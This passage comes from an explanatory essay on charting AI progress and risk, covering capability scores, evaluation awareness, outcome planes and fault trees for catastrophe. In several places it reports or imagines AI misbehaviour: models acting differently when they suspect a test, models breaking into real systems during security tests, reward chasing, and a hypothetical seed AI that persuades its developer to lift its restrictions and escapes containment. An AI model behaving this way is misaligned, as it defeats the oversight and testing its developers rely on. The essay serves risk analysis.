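| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

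Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. It could, for example, exclude text like that in the test set from its training data. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be dangerous in itself, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score or pursue goals its developers never intended.

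Pachocki had already listed the first problem among the weaknesses of his proposal, noting that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. OpenAI wants to use perplexity together with other evaluations, so the table counts against relying on perplexity alone, which OpenAI didn't propose. The other two objections are stronger, because if the perplexity limit is the one that constrains companies, they will have a reason to game it and to shift their effort, whatever else they measure.

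Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including scores like the index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and resident outside auditors. Unlike perplexity, the index captures what developers add after pretraining, but only the parts that existing benchmarks test.

### Ahead at one thing, behind at another

Any single score also averages over skills that advance at different speeds. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. Marcus noted, however, that Mythos was not far off the trend on the general index.

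So the model was ordinary for its date on one scale and seven months early on another. Even "cyber capability" would be too coarse a label for Halden's new model, which is good at finding security flaws. A model that finds flaws helps defenders, who can repair them, but one that is better at exploiting known flaws helps attackers more, at least until everyone has installed the repairs.

OpenAI's records show that its agents were similarly uneven at research. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

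AI's abilities differ even more between engineering and invention. AI can now write very large programs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

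An earlier METR test had a similar result. Volunteers had already made the training of a small language model 33 times faster, and agents tried to speed it up further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best agents achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5% with budgets of up to $10,000. The project's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

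This is partly because of how developers train the models. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct, so reinforcement learning works well in those fields. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The choice of a research question is much harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests included some work of this kind and that models are improving at it, but that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

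AI can have a substantial effect on research despite poor results at invention, because most research is other work. According to the same article, METR's study of Anthropic found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

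### Access

A capability score leaves out what a system has access to. If Halden's model can only answer questions, a person has to carry out any break-in it describes. The same model can carry out the break-in itself if it can run programs on the internet and has a customer's passwords. Because Carlsmith's scale includes access, a developer can move its frontier by connecting a model to more systems, without training anything.

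In 2026, several companies accidentally let models under test reach real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into such systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. That error would not have changed their capability scores. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), an article on Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, mentions that OpenAI, Google and Meta also reported that models under test had reached the internet or entered websites.

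Tools also change a model's score. METR runs most models inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a model use a computer and work through many steps. A better scaffold can lengthen the horizon of an unchanged model. A developer might therefore test a model, find it well below a threshold, and sell it a few months later with tools that raise it above that threshold.

### When the model suspects a test

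The safety range is even harder to measure than the frontier, because it depends on how a system will behave as well as what it can do. Developers estimate how a model will behave by observing it in situations where it could misbehave. This method assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as it would elsewhere, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, undermines that assumption.

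AI models now commonly consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 30% of the tests, its developer will see misbehaviour in 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3% of them. If a later model has the same tendencies but suspects 96% of the tests, the developer will see misbehaviour in only 1.4%. The later model looks about five times safer only because it is better at recognising tests.

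Anthropic's published scores may contain some of this effect. IT之家 lists misalignment scores from the company's automated tests of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall, which is an improvement, as the models get larger, but Kaplan cautions that rising evaluation awareness makes this trend harder to interpret. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the improvement would hold outside the tests.

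A model that thinks nothing is at stake may also behave worse in a test than it would in real use. In Anthropic's security incidents, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and attacked recklessly. A developer therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps because signs of evaluation awareness often appear there. But Kaplan acknowledges that stronger models can reason more without writing it out, and Pachocki expects evaluation awareness to increase as perplexity falls. On Carlsmith's diagram, the safety range would become harder to mark precisely as the frontier approached it.

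### Order without distance

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but one more point on a benchmark may stand for a small improvement or a large one. This rules out many claims about capability curves, such as that the latest model improved twice as much as the one before. Claims about order mostly still hold, since a model that scores higher on a good test is probably better at whatever the test measures.

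Part of Carlsmith's picture requires only that capability levels can be ranked. If a developer can place the frontier and the safety range on the same scale, stretching the scale doesn't change the day they meet. But it can change whether the margin between them appears to grow or shrink. Suppose a developer's model has a time horizon of 8 hours and its safeguards are adequate for a horizon of up to 16. A year later the figures are 16 and 28. The margin has grown from 8 hours to 12, which makes the developer look safer, but it has shrunk from one doubling to about 0.8 of a doubling. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the safeguards don't improve, the developer had 3.6 months to spare at first and has 2.9 now.

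A single scale can also show a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Because the two scales are built differently, two accelerations within six months are better evidence than one, which could be a quirk of the measure. However, both scales draw heavily on skills that are easy to test.

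The time horizon is most practical as a trigger in an if-then commitment. Halden could run a full set of security tests each time the horizon doubles, then base its release decision on the results and on the access that customers will get. If the tests are triggered too early, the company loses a few weeks. If a model becomes far better at exploiting software flaws without triggering the tests, the company may release something dangerous, so it also needs a separate trigger for that skill.

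## What does a second axis add?

A time horizon or a perplexity score measures how far AI has advanced, but an advance can bring both a good outcome and a bad one closer. A diagram with one axis places both outcomes further along the same line. Adding a second axis lets the diagram show the distance to each outcome separately, so a reader can compare how fast the world is approaching them.

Shovelain and Kristoffersson drew their plane for humanity as a whole. In their good outcome, society has enough wisdom and coordination to protect itself permanently against existential catastrophe, perhaps with the help of a friendly AI. In the bad outcome, such a catastrophe has happened. Both are absorbing states, meaning the world can't leave them, so its long-term future depends on which one it reaches first.

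### Direction and speed

Suppose the world is 10 units from the bad outcome and 20 from the good one. Each year it moves 1 unit towards the bad outcome and 1.5 towards the good one. It reaches the bad outcome after 10 years, still 5 units short of the good one. It would reach the good outcome first only if it moved towards it more than twice as fast as towards the bad one, because the good outcome is twice as far away.

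| Change | Speed towards bad | Speed towards good | Years to bad | Years to good | Reached first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.3 | Bad |
| Halve both speeds | 0.5 | 0.75 | 20 | 26.7 | Bad |
| Halve only the speed towards bad | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 13.3 | Good |
| Raise only the speed towards good | 1 | 2.5 | 10 | 8 | Good |

Halving both speeds gives people ten more years, which they would surely value, but the world still follows the same path to the same place. Anyone who wants a slowdown to change the outcome has to show that it would affect one speed more than the other.

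Shovelain and Kristoffersson give the example of a society that stops developing general AI capability and works only on friendly AI. Its path turns straight towards the good outcome if people can separate the two kinds of progress. That may be hard, since research that helps people understand a model can also help them make it more capable.

One reader of Shovelain and Kristoffersson's article suggested using the plane to judge research projects. If the world is 100 units from the good outcome and 10 from the bad one, a funder would accept only projects that bring the good outcome at least 10 units closer for each unit they bring the bad one closer. By this test, Halden should hold its model back. Its staff put the world 1,500 researcher-years from the good outcome and 1,000 from the bad one, so a project needs a ratio of at least 1.5. Holding the model back brought the good outcome 100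 researcher-years closer and the bad one 50, a ratio of 2. Immediate release had a ratio of 0.5.

### When the overall speed matters

Halving both speeds leaves the outcome unchanged only if nothing outside the diagram can end the journey and no safety progress depends on time alone, and either condition could easily fail.

In the last row of the table, the world reaches the good outcome after 8 years. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a pandemic or a war unrelated to AI destroys civilisation, the world has a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of getting through those 8 years. At half speed, reaching that outcome takes 16 years and the chance of getting through them falls to 85%, so the slowdown makes the good outcome less likely.

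Suppose that in the first row, 1 of the 1.5 units of yearly progress towards the good outcome comes from governments negotiating an inspection treaty, at a pace that doesn't depend on AI development, and only the other 0.5 comes from AI development. If AI development runs at half speed, the world moves 0.5 units a year towards the bad outcome and 1.25 towards the good one. It reaches the good outcome after 16 years, four years before it would have reached the bad one, so the same slowdown now prevents a catastrophe. Calculations of the optimal waiting time have to weigh these two effects against each other.

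The philosopher Toby Ord raises a similar problem for technological progress in general. In *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), he argues that whether faster progress is good depends crucially on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Diagrams in Forethought's version of the paper illustrate the two cases. If something unrelated to progress fixes the end date, faster progress gives people more time at a high quality of life. But if a technology inevitably causes extinction soon after its discovery, faster progress also brings extinction sooner. Since people know so little about which case applies, Ord suggests either finding out more or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. In the invented example, the second option means changing the ratio of the two speeds.

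### Steps of unknown size

Nobody knows the world's position or its speed, so Shovelain and Kristoffersson replace the single path with a spread of possible paths. The analyst starts with a probability for each position, then repeatedly applies a transition matrix, a table of the chances of moving from each position to every other. The result resembles a random walk with drift, in which the steps are random but tend in one direction on average.

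Suppose the world moves one unit at a time, and each step has a three-in-four chance of being towards the good outcome and is otherwise towards the bad one. It reaches the good outcome if it takes 20 good steps before it takes 10 bad ones. A straight path at the average rate, three units towards the good outcome for every one towards the bad, would reach the good outcome first. The random path does so only 83% of the time.

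If the world instead moves in leaps of ten units, two good leaps have to come before a single bad one, which has a 0.75², or 56%, chance of happening. The average direction is the same, but large leaps favour the nearer outcome, which here is the bad one. This is a reason to worry more about a research breakthrough than about the same amount of progress in small pieces. The reader who proposed the ratio test also wanted funders to reject any project with at least a 1% chance of causing a ten-unit leap towards the bad outcome, because one such leap would be enough to reach it.

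Taking the steps half as often would leave both percentages unchanged, as long as the two conditions hold. But in practice, speed and direction may be related. For example, companies in a race might advance faster and also neglect safety, so the fastest paths would also head most directly for catastrophe. Shovelain and Kristoffersson want the probabilities to allow for such connections.

### Finding the disagreement

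The plane is also useful to people who disagree about a plan. Suppose two researchers both think the world is 20 units from the good outcome and moves one unit a year towards each outcome. They agree that a research programme would take 12 years to produce results and would then stop all movement towards the bad outcome. One thinks the bad outcome is 10 units away and the other thinks it is 15.

The first researcher expects the programme to finish two years too late. The second expects it to finish with three units to spare, and the world then to reach the good outcome. If they argued only about whether to fund the programme, each might think the other had misjudged the research. Once they mark their starting points on the plane, they can see that they disagree about how hard it is to build an unfriendly AI, and can look for evidence about that.

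Shovelain and Kristoffersson use a similar pair of starting points. But the method works only if both people mean the same thing by a unit. Of the units the article suggests, actual time and probability would defeat much of the plane's purpose.

If distance means actual time, the plane would show little more than two forecast dates. The world might be 10 years from the bad outcome and 20 from the good one. If the forecasts are right, each year takes one year off both distances, so there are no separate speeds to compare. A slowdown would appear as a sudden jump away from both outcomes.

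If distance depends on an outcome's eventual probability, the second axis may be redundant. When the world must end in one outcome or the other, a 30% chance of the bad one means a 70% chance of the good one, and a single line could show both.

Measures of remaining work, such as hours or computing time, let the two distances change independently, but they are hard to estimate. Shovelain and Kristoffersson suggest projecting how much computing power general AI will need, or how often researchers have the necessary insights, but they admit that nobody knows all the possible designs. They recommend using several measures together.

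The required ratio of speeds also depends on the unit. If the units on the good axis were half as long, the good outcome would be 40 units away, and the world would have to approach it four times as fast as the bad one. The world's measured speed along that axis would also double, so it would still reach the same outcome first. But if some units represent more work than others, as points on many capability benchmarks do, a path that has been straight so far may bend later.

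### Curves without a scale

It helps to know whether somebody measured a position on a map, asked people to estimate it, or simply drew it. Most of the curves in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* have time on the horizontal axis and an unspecified measure of civilisation's total size on the vertical one. Baum and colleagues deliberately left the vertical axis unlabelled because different ethical theories give weight to different things, such as total wellbeing or the condition of the worst off. They drew these curves only as illustrations.

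One of their graphs does have a scale. It shows United Nations estimates of world population from 1950 to 2015, followed by projections to 2100 with a 95% range of roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion. Another shows the chance that survivors of a catastrophe would redevelop agriculture. Baum and colleagues present this curve as a hand-drawn sketch to show how tentative it is. More people who draw scenario maps could do this, since readers are less likely to mistake a hand-drawn line for data.

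Delay can look very different in the curves than in the state-space model. Baum and colleagues compare a civilisation that grows as 2ᵗ with one that grows as 2ᵗ⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the delay. With a delay of three doubling times, the late civilisation is an eighth as large at any given date. If growth stops for both on the same date, it stays an eighth as large. It catches up only if growth stops at a fixed size, such as the largest that available resources can support. Delay lowers the long-run curve in three of the four cases they draw, including one in which civilisation crashes on a fixed date.

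Each pair of curves assumes that delaying AI has no effect on which kind of future follows, so any argument against delay based on the curves depends on that assumption. In the state-space model, the whole argument for delay is that it might affect which kind we get. But that model leaves out how large or prosperous the good outcome is, so it can't show what would be lost by delaying.

### A map of strategies

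*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) uses a heat map to compare three strategies. The map's axes are the difficulty of alignment and the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. The colours show which strategy looks best in each combination.

Under cooperative development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first. A global moratorium slows or stops the most advanced AI development.

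Difficulty runs from 1, where present techniques are enough, to 10, where alignment is impossible. Martin and colleagues favour cooperation if there is enough time, however hard alignment is. If alignment is easy but the AI is less than five years away, strategic advantage becomes more attractive. They favour a moratorium if alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, or if alignment is easier but timelines are extremely short. The second axis is useful here because neither a forecast date nor an estimate of difficulty is enough on its own to choose a strategy.

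Martin and colleagues chose the colours using their own judgement. They assumed that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also rank the moratorium as the hardest of the three to bring about, but the heat map doesn't show this.

A government also has to consider the less likely squares, not just follow the colour of the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and a 20% chance that it is very hard. On an invented scale, cooperation is worth 10 points if alignment is easy and −50 if it is very hard, while a moratorium is worth 7 and 0 respectively. Cooperation is better if alignment is easy, but its average is −2, compared with 5.6 for the moratorium. This assumes that the moratorium works. Martin and colleagues warn that a failed one could be much worse than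 none, because it might mostly slow down the most careful developers.

The world's position on this map also changes over time. Suppose alignment is easy and the AI arrives in 2034. In 2024 it is ten years away, and the map favours cooperation. By 2030 it is four years away, and the map leans towards strategic advantage. A moratorium would lengthen the timeline and move the world back, possibly into the region that favours cooperation. A government therefore has to consider which strategies it can later abandon. Martin and colleagues think cooperation is the easiest to abandon, whereas a country that has started a race will struggle to persuade others to cooperate.

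### Dots and data

Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 34 futures on a plane, with human control on the horizontal axis and human wellbeing on the vertical one. Humans and AI coexist in some way in 26 of them, and the other 8 are routes to an AI takeover. The two axes separate control from wellbeing, which a single scale from good to bad would merge. People might live very well under an AI that makes all the important decisions, or keep control and live badly.

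Globaia concludes from the clustering of the dots that most scenarios involve surrendering control, but it gives no rule for placing a dot, and the clustering also depends on which scenarios it included. Splitting one takeover scenario into five versions would enlarge the cluster without changing the real danger. The plot supports the claim that loss of control can take many forms, but not that it is likely.

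The same site also charts people's estimates of the probability that AI ends badly. Globaia plotted only figures that people had stated and removed those it couldn't trace. The estimates may all be wrong, but a reader can check who gave each one and what question they were answering.

Measured positions are easier to find for individual AI models. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, which they draw as a 45-degree line. "Red lines" for catastrophic risks lie below and to the right of it, where capability is far ahead of safety, and a "yellow line" serves as an early warning. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, adopts the idea as a long-term principle but allows short-term fluctuations.

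The angle means little unless the two axes use comparable units. If researchers changed the safety scale from 0–100 to 0–200, the same progress would make an angle of about 63 degrees instead of 45. Carlsmith's diagram avoids this problem because its safety range is a level of capability, on the same scale as the frontier.

Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives benchmark scores for the capability and safety of models from 15 developers in 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. On Yang and colleagues' plane, they would lie further to the right at about the same height.

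Concordia AI also identified the models for which no other model was both more capable and less safe, and most of them were reasoning models. This comparison uses only a ranking on each axis, so it avoids the problem with the angle. The scores depend on how models behave in tests, such as whether they refuse harmful requests. They also leave out conditions in the world. Two equally safe models can pose very different dangers if one has a thousand users and the other has a hundred million.

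## How do branching diagrams turn stories into probabilities?

A tree shows which events would lead to an outcome, while a position on a plane shows only how far the world is from it. If an analyst also gives each event a probability, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate a probability for the outcome, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. That number can depend more on how the analyst connects the events than on any single estimate.

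### Gates and branches

Halden's fault tree had an attack on a hospital at the top. Suppose the staff estimate a 50% chance that the model can find a usable flaw and an 80% chance that somebody wants to use it. They also estimate a 20% chance that an attacker tricks the safeguards and a 10% chance that one steals the model.

The easiest way to calculate the OR gate that joins trickery and theft is to start with the chance that neither succeeds. If they are independent, that chance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards. At the AND gate above it, the staff multiply the chances of all three conditions and get 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.28, or about 11%.

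If a six-month wait cut the chance of trickery from 20% to 5%, the probability of the top event would fall to about 6%. Preventing theft but releasing the model immediately would reduce it to 8%, and preventing theft and waiting six months would reduce it to 2%.

An event tree runs the other way, from a starting event to its possible results. Suppose Halden releases the model. There is an 80% chance that a customer attempts a break-in, a 75% chance that the safeguards stop the attempt and, if they don't, a 50% chance that the monitoring team catches it in time. Multiplying the probabilities along the path to real damage gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10%. The other paths end with no attempt (20%), a blocked attempt (60%) and an attempt caught in time (10%), so the four add up to 100%.

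The 50% for monitoring is a conditional probability, meaning it applies only if the earlier events on the path have happened. The team might catch 90% of all attempts, but the ones that get past the safeguards are probably the cleverest. Using 90% here would make the release look five times safer than it is.

### One route to catastrophe

Barrett and Baum built their fault tree around a "seed AI", an AI that can repeatedly improve itself. The tree's top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which requires six conditions to hold. Three give the AI enough power to dominate the world: a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, somebody creates a seed AI, and containment fails. The other three make it use that power unsafely: people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

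One route begins with an AI that is below human level in most respects but very good at programming and AI research. In the diagram, this AI sits under an OR gate with other kinds of seed AI, such as a complete emulation of a human brain. The AI writes better versions of itself slowly enough that people could intervene, but they fail to stop it before it becomes superintelligent. Its developers have restricted it to answering questions, and it persuades one of them to remove the restriction.

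During the takeoff, the developers try to shape the AI's goals through reward and punishment. Their theory is wrong, and they give it a goal, such as playing chess well, that is harmful when pursued without limit. The AI never develops safer goals and is too powerful to deter, so all six conditions hold.

Several of the tree's decision boxes have arrows to events on this route. A review board could stop the original project or require containment. People with enhanced abilities, perhaps through brain-computer interfaces, might keep up with a slow takeoff. Stronger confinement could prevent the escape, and safety research could correct the theory. Any of these would block this route if it worked perfectly, but other routes might stay open. Enhanced people couldn't keep up with a sudden takeoff, for instance, and a review board might not know about a secret project.

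Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each event it could affect, because it may work better on some events than on others. They draw 30 arrows for safety research because each of three approaches to giving an AI safe goals can fail in five ways, either before or during takeoff.

An intervention can also help in one part of the tree and do harm in another. Delaying a seed AI would give its makers more time to work out how to give it safe goals. But the AI might then take off faster, because it would have better hardware, and so be harder to contain. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Restricting the most advanced models to governments or trusted groups reduces some dangers, but may increase the risk that a few people gain too much power.

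The tree's logic is its hardest part to settle. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" containment of the superintelligence fails, but explain that an AI gains its advantage only if it takes off *and* escapes. If each failure has a 50% chance and they are independent, the probability that containment fails is 75% with "or" and 25% with "and". Their definition of containment fits "and", since either measure alone would deny the AI its advantage.

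Other gates are marked "AND/OR?", deliberately leaving open whether all the inputs must occur or just one. One such gate joins the failures of four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI. Any one measure may be enough for safety, in which case all four have to fail. Or all four may be necessary, because safe goals are useless if they change during takeoff, and then a single failure is enough. If each measure fails half the time, independently of the others, the chance of overall failure is 6% in the first case and 94% in the second.

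Barrett and Baum suggest giving a probability to each version of the gate. With equal weights, the answer would be 50%, an average of two very different claims about how AI safety works. They leave assigning probabilities to later work.

### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that each step in a chain of events would happen by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. He considered AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion.

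| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that won't seek power in unintended ways than AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
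| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was least sure about the third step. He expected making such an AI safe in every possible situation to be very difficult, but developers need it to be safe only in the situations it will actually encounter, and testing should reveal many problems first. He put the fifth step at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human control.

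The table also works as an event tree with an exit at each step. The largest exit, at 35%, is that nobody can build such AI by 2070. The next largest, at 31%, comes at the third step, where alignment turns out to be manageable. Much of the apparent safety therefore comes from the 2070 deadline, and Carlsmith says a later date would raise the total risk.

These figures date from April 2021. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps in the report. Even if the first step were certain, the other 2021 figures would give a product of only 8%, so at least one of them would have to rise for the total to exceed 10%.

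Carlsmith warned against taking the total too seriously. It ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also treated the total as a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, since one could happen without all six steps, for example if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

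### Four ways to survive

One can also ask what would save humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity. For humanity to survive, one of the steps has to fail, and they describe two ways for each to do so:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
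- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

One paper compares the fate of humanity to a series of up to four coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second coin, and so on. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The coins may be biased, and each bias is a conditional probability because a coin is tossed only if all the earlier ones landed tails.

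| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Compared with the strong optimist, the pessimist thinks each barrier is a ninth as likely to work and destruction is 6,561 times as likely. Multiplying the probabilities turns ordinary disagreements about each barrier into a much larger one about the outcome.

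Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident because each story has its own difficulty. AI that helps improve AI may overcome a technical plateau. A ban needs worldwide agreement, but each country and company gains by continuing to develop AI. Powerful AI may compete with people for resources and will have reason to resist human attempts to control it. Oversight has to keep working as AI changes, and new abilities may appear before anyone has safeguards for them.

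The last difficulty is largely due to time, since the period considered is a few thousand years. One coin flip can therefore represent a thousand separate yearly tests. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of working each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that one of the plateaus will save humanity must also be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight if the plateaus fail, or the total risk won't fall below 5%. This challenges optimists, but it isn't independent evidence of danger, because the 5% comes from estimates that Cappelen and colleagues find reasonable. An optimist with good evidence for a plateau can still reject that figure.

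### Which side gets the "and"?

The moderate optimist gives each barrier only an even chance of working, but still expects humanity to survive 94% of the time. A good outcome might instead need five things to go right: enough time, workable alignment methods, careful companies, competent governments and protection against misuse. If each has an independent 80% chance, all five go right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so someone who is hopeful about each one should still expect to miss the good outcome.

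In the first calculation, any one barrier is enough to prevent catastrophe, while in the second, any one failure is enough to prevent the good outcome. (Catastrophe and the good outcome aren't exact opposites, because humanity could end up with a mediocre outcome.) People who disagree about the risk may therefore agree on most of the percentages but disagree about whether every barrier must fail for things to go badly or one failure is enough.

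Multiplying the probabilities of each stage in a story can make either doom or survival look unlikely. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that a story of doom with five stages, each 80% likely, has only about a one-in-three chance of coming true. The blogger's own estimates gave a 2.6% chance of extinction or lasting loss of control through misaligned AI. If the five stages were instead requirements for survival, the same calculation would give survival only about a one-in-three chance.

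Nate Soares of MIRI made this objection to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021). Carlsmith had tried to reduce the effect of framing by restating his steps as ways for things to go well, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same tree with the labels reversed, since any one of the good events was still enough to avoid catastrophe. He argued that a real alternative would list what survival requires. For example, he gave a 50% chance of having at least 20 years to prepare, a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy and a 60% chance that researchers approach it seriously and competently. If survival needs all three, its probability is 22.5%.

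Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that all three conditions are strictly necessary. People might survive with less time or a less competent research community. Suppose they always survive if all three conditions hold, which has a 22.5% chance, and survive 30% of the time otherwise. The chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%, twice what it would be if all three were necessary. Anyone arguing that survival has many requirements therefore has to show that each one is necessary.

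In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin within current lifetimes above 90%, arguing that most possible outcomes are ruinous.

### When failures share a cause

The four barriers that each fail half the time are more likely to fail together if they all depend on how carefully the world handles AI. If the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and each barrier fails 10% of the time in a careful world and 90% of the time in a careless one, each still fails half the time overall. But all four fail together 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they were independent.

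This happens because the first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance that the second barrier fails from 50% to 82%. The chances for the third and fourth barriers rise to about 89% and 90%, so the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90, or about 33%. Multiplication still works, but only if the analyst estimates each chance as if the earlier failures had happened, instead of using 50% at every step.

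In Halden's event tree, the safeguards and the monitoring might run on the same AI model, so any trick that gets past one would also get past the other. The chance of damage would then be 20% instead of 10%. Halden could reduce that chance by using a different model for monitoring, even one that was no better on average.

Correlation can also make good outcomes more likely. If the five requirements for a good outcome all depended on the same thing, they would tend to be met together, and the chance of meeting all five could be much higher than 33%. However, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a disaster that needs several conditions can't be more likely than any one of them. The same limit applies to good outcomes, so correlation could raise the chance of all four failures to at most 50%, and of all five successes to at most 80%.

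In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith considered what might link the probabilities of his steps. A very fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilisation could make several steps more likely at once. Evidence can also link them. The difficulty of alignment probably doesn't affect when powerful AI arrives, but if one theory predicted both and one prediction came true, that would be a reason to trust the other.

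Soares thought the fourth and fifth steps were especially linked, because few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they were wasting COVID-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith thought instead that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people might well lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. But he was sympathetic to Soares's point about capability, and was considering a higher probability for the fifth step. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double the total to about 10%.

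### Is it a fallacy to multiply?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, named this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes three parts of the criticism. People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages have happened. They forget that an outcome may be possible without some of the stages. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages.

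Soares applied the last point to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who gives each step about 50%, to seem reasonably uncertain, will get about 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures, and Soares feared that it came mostly from the method. Soares's own quick estimates showed a milder version of the effect. He got 77% with three steps and 69% with six.

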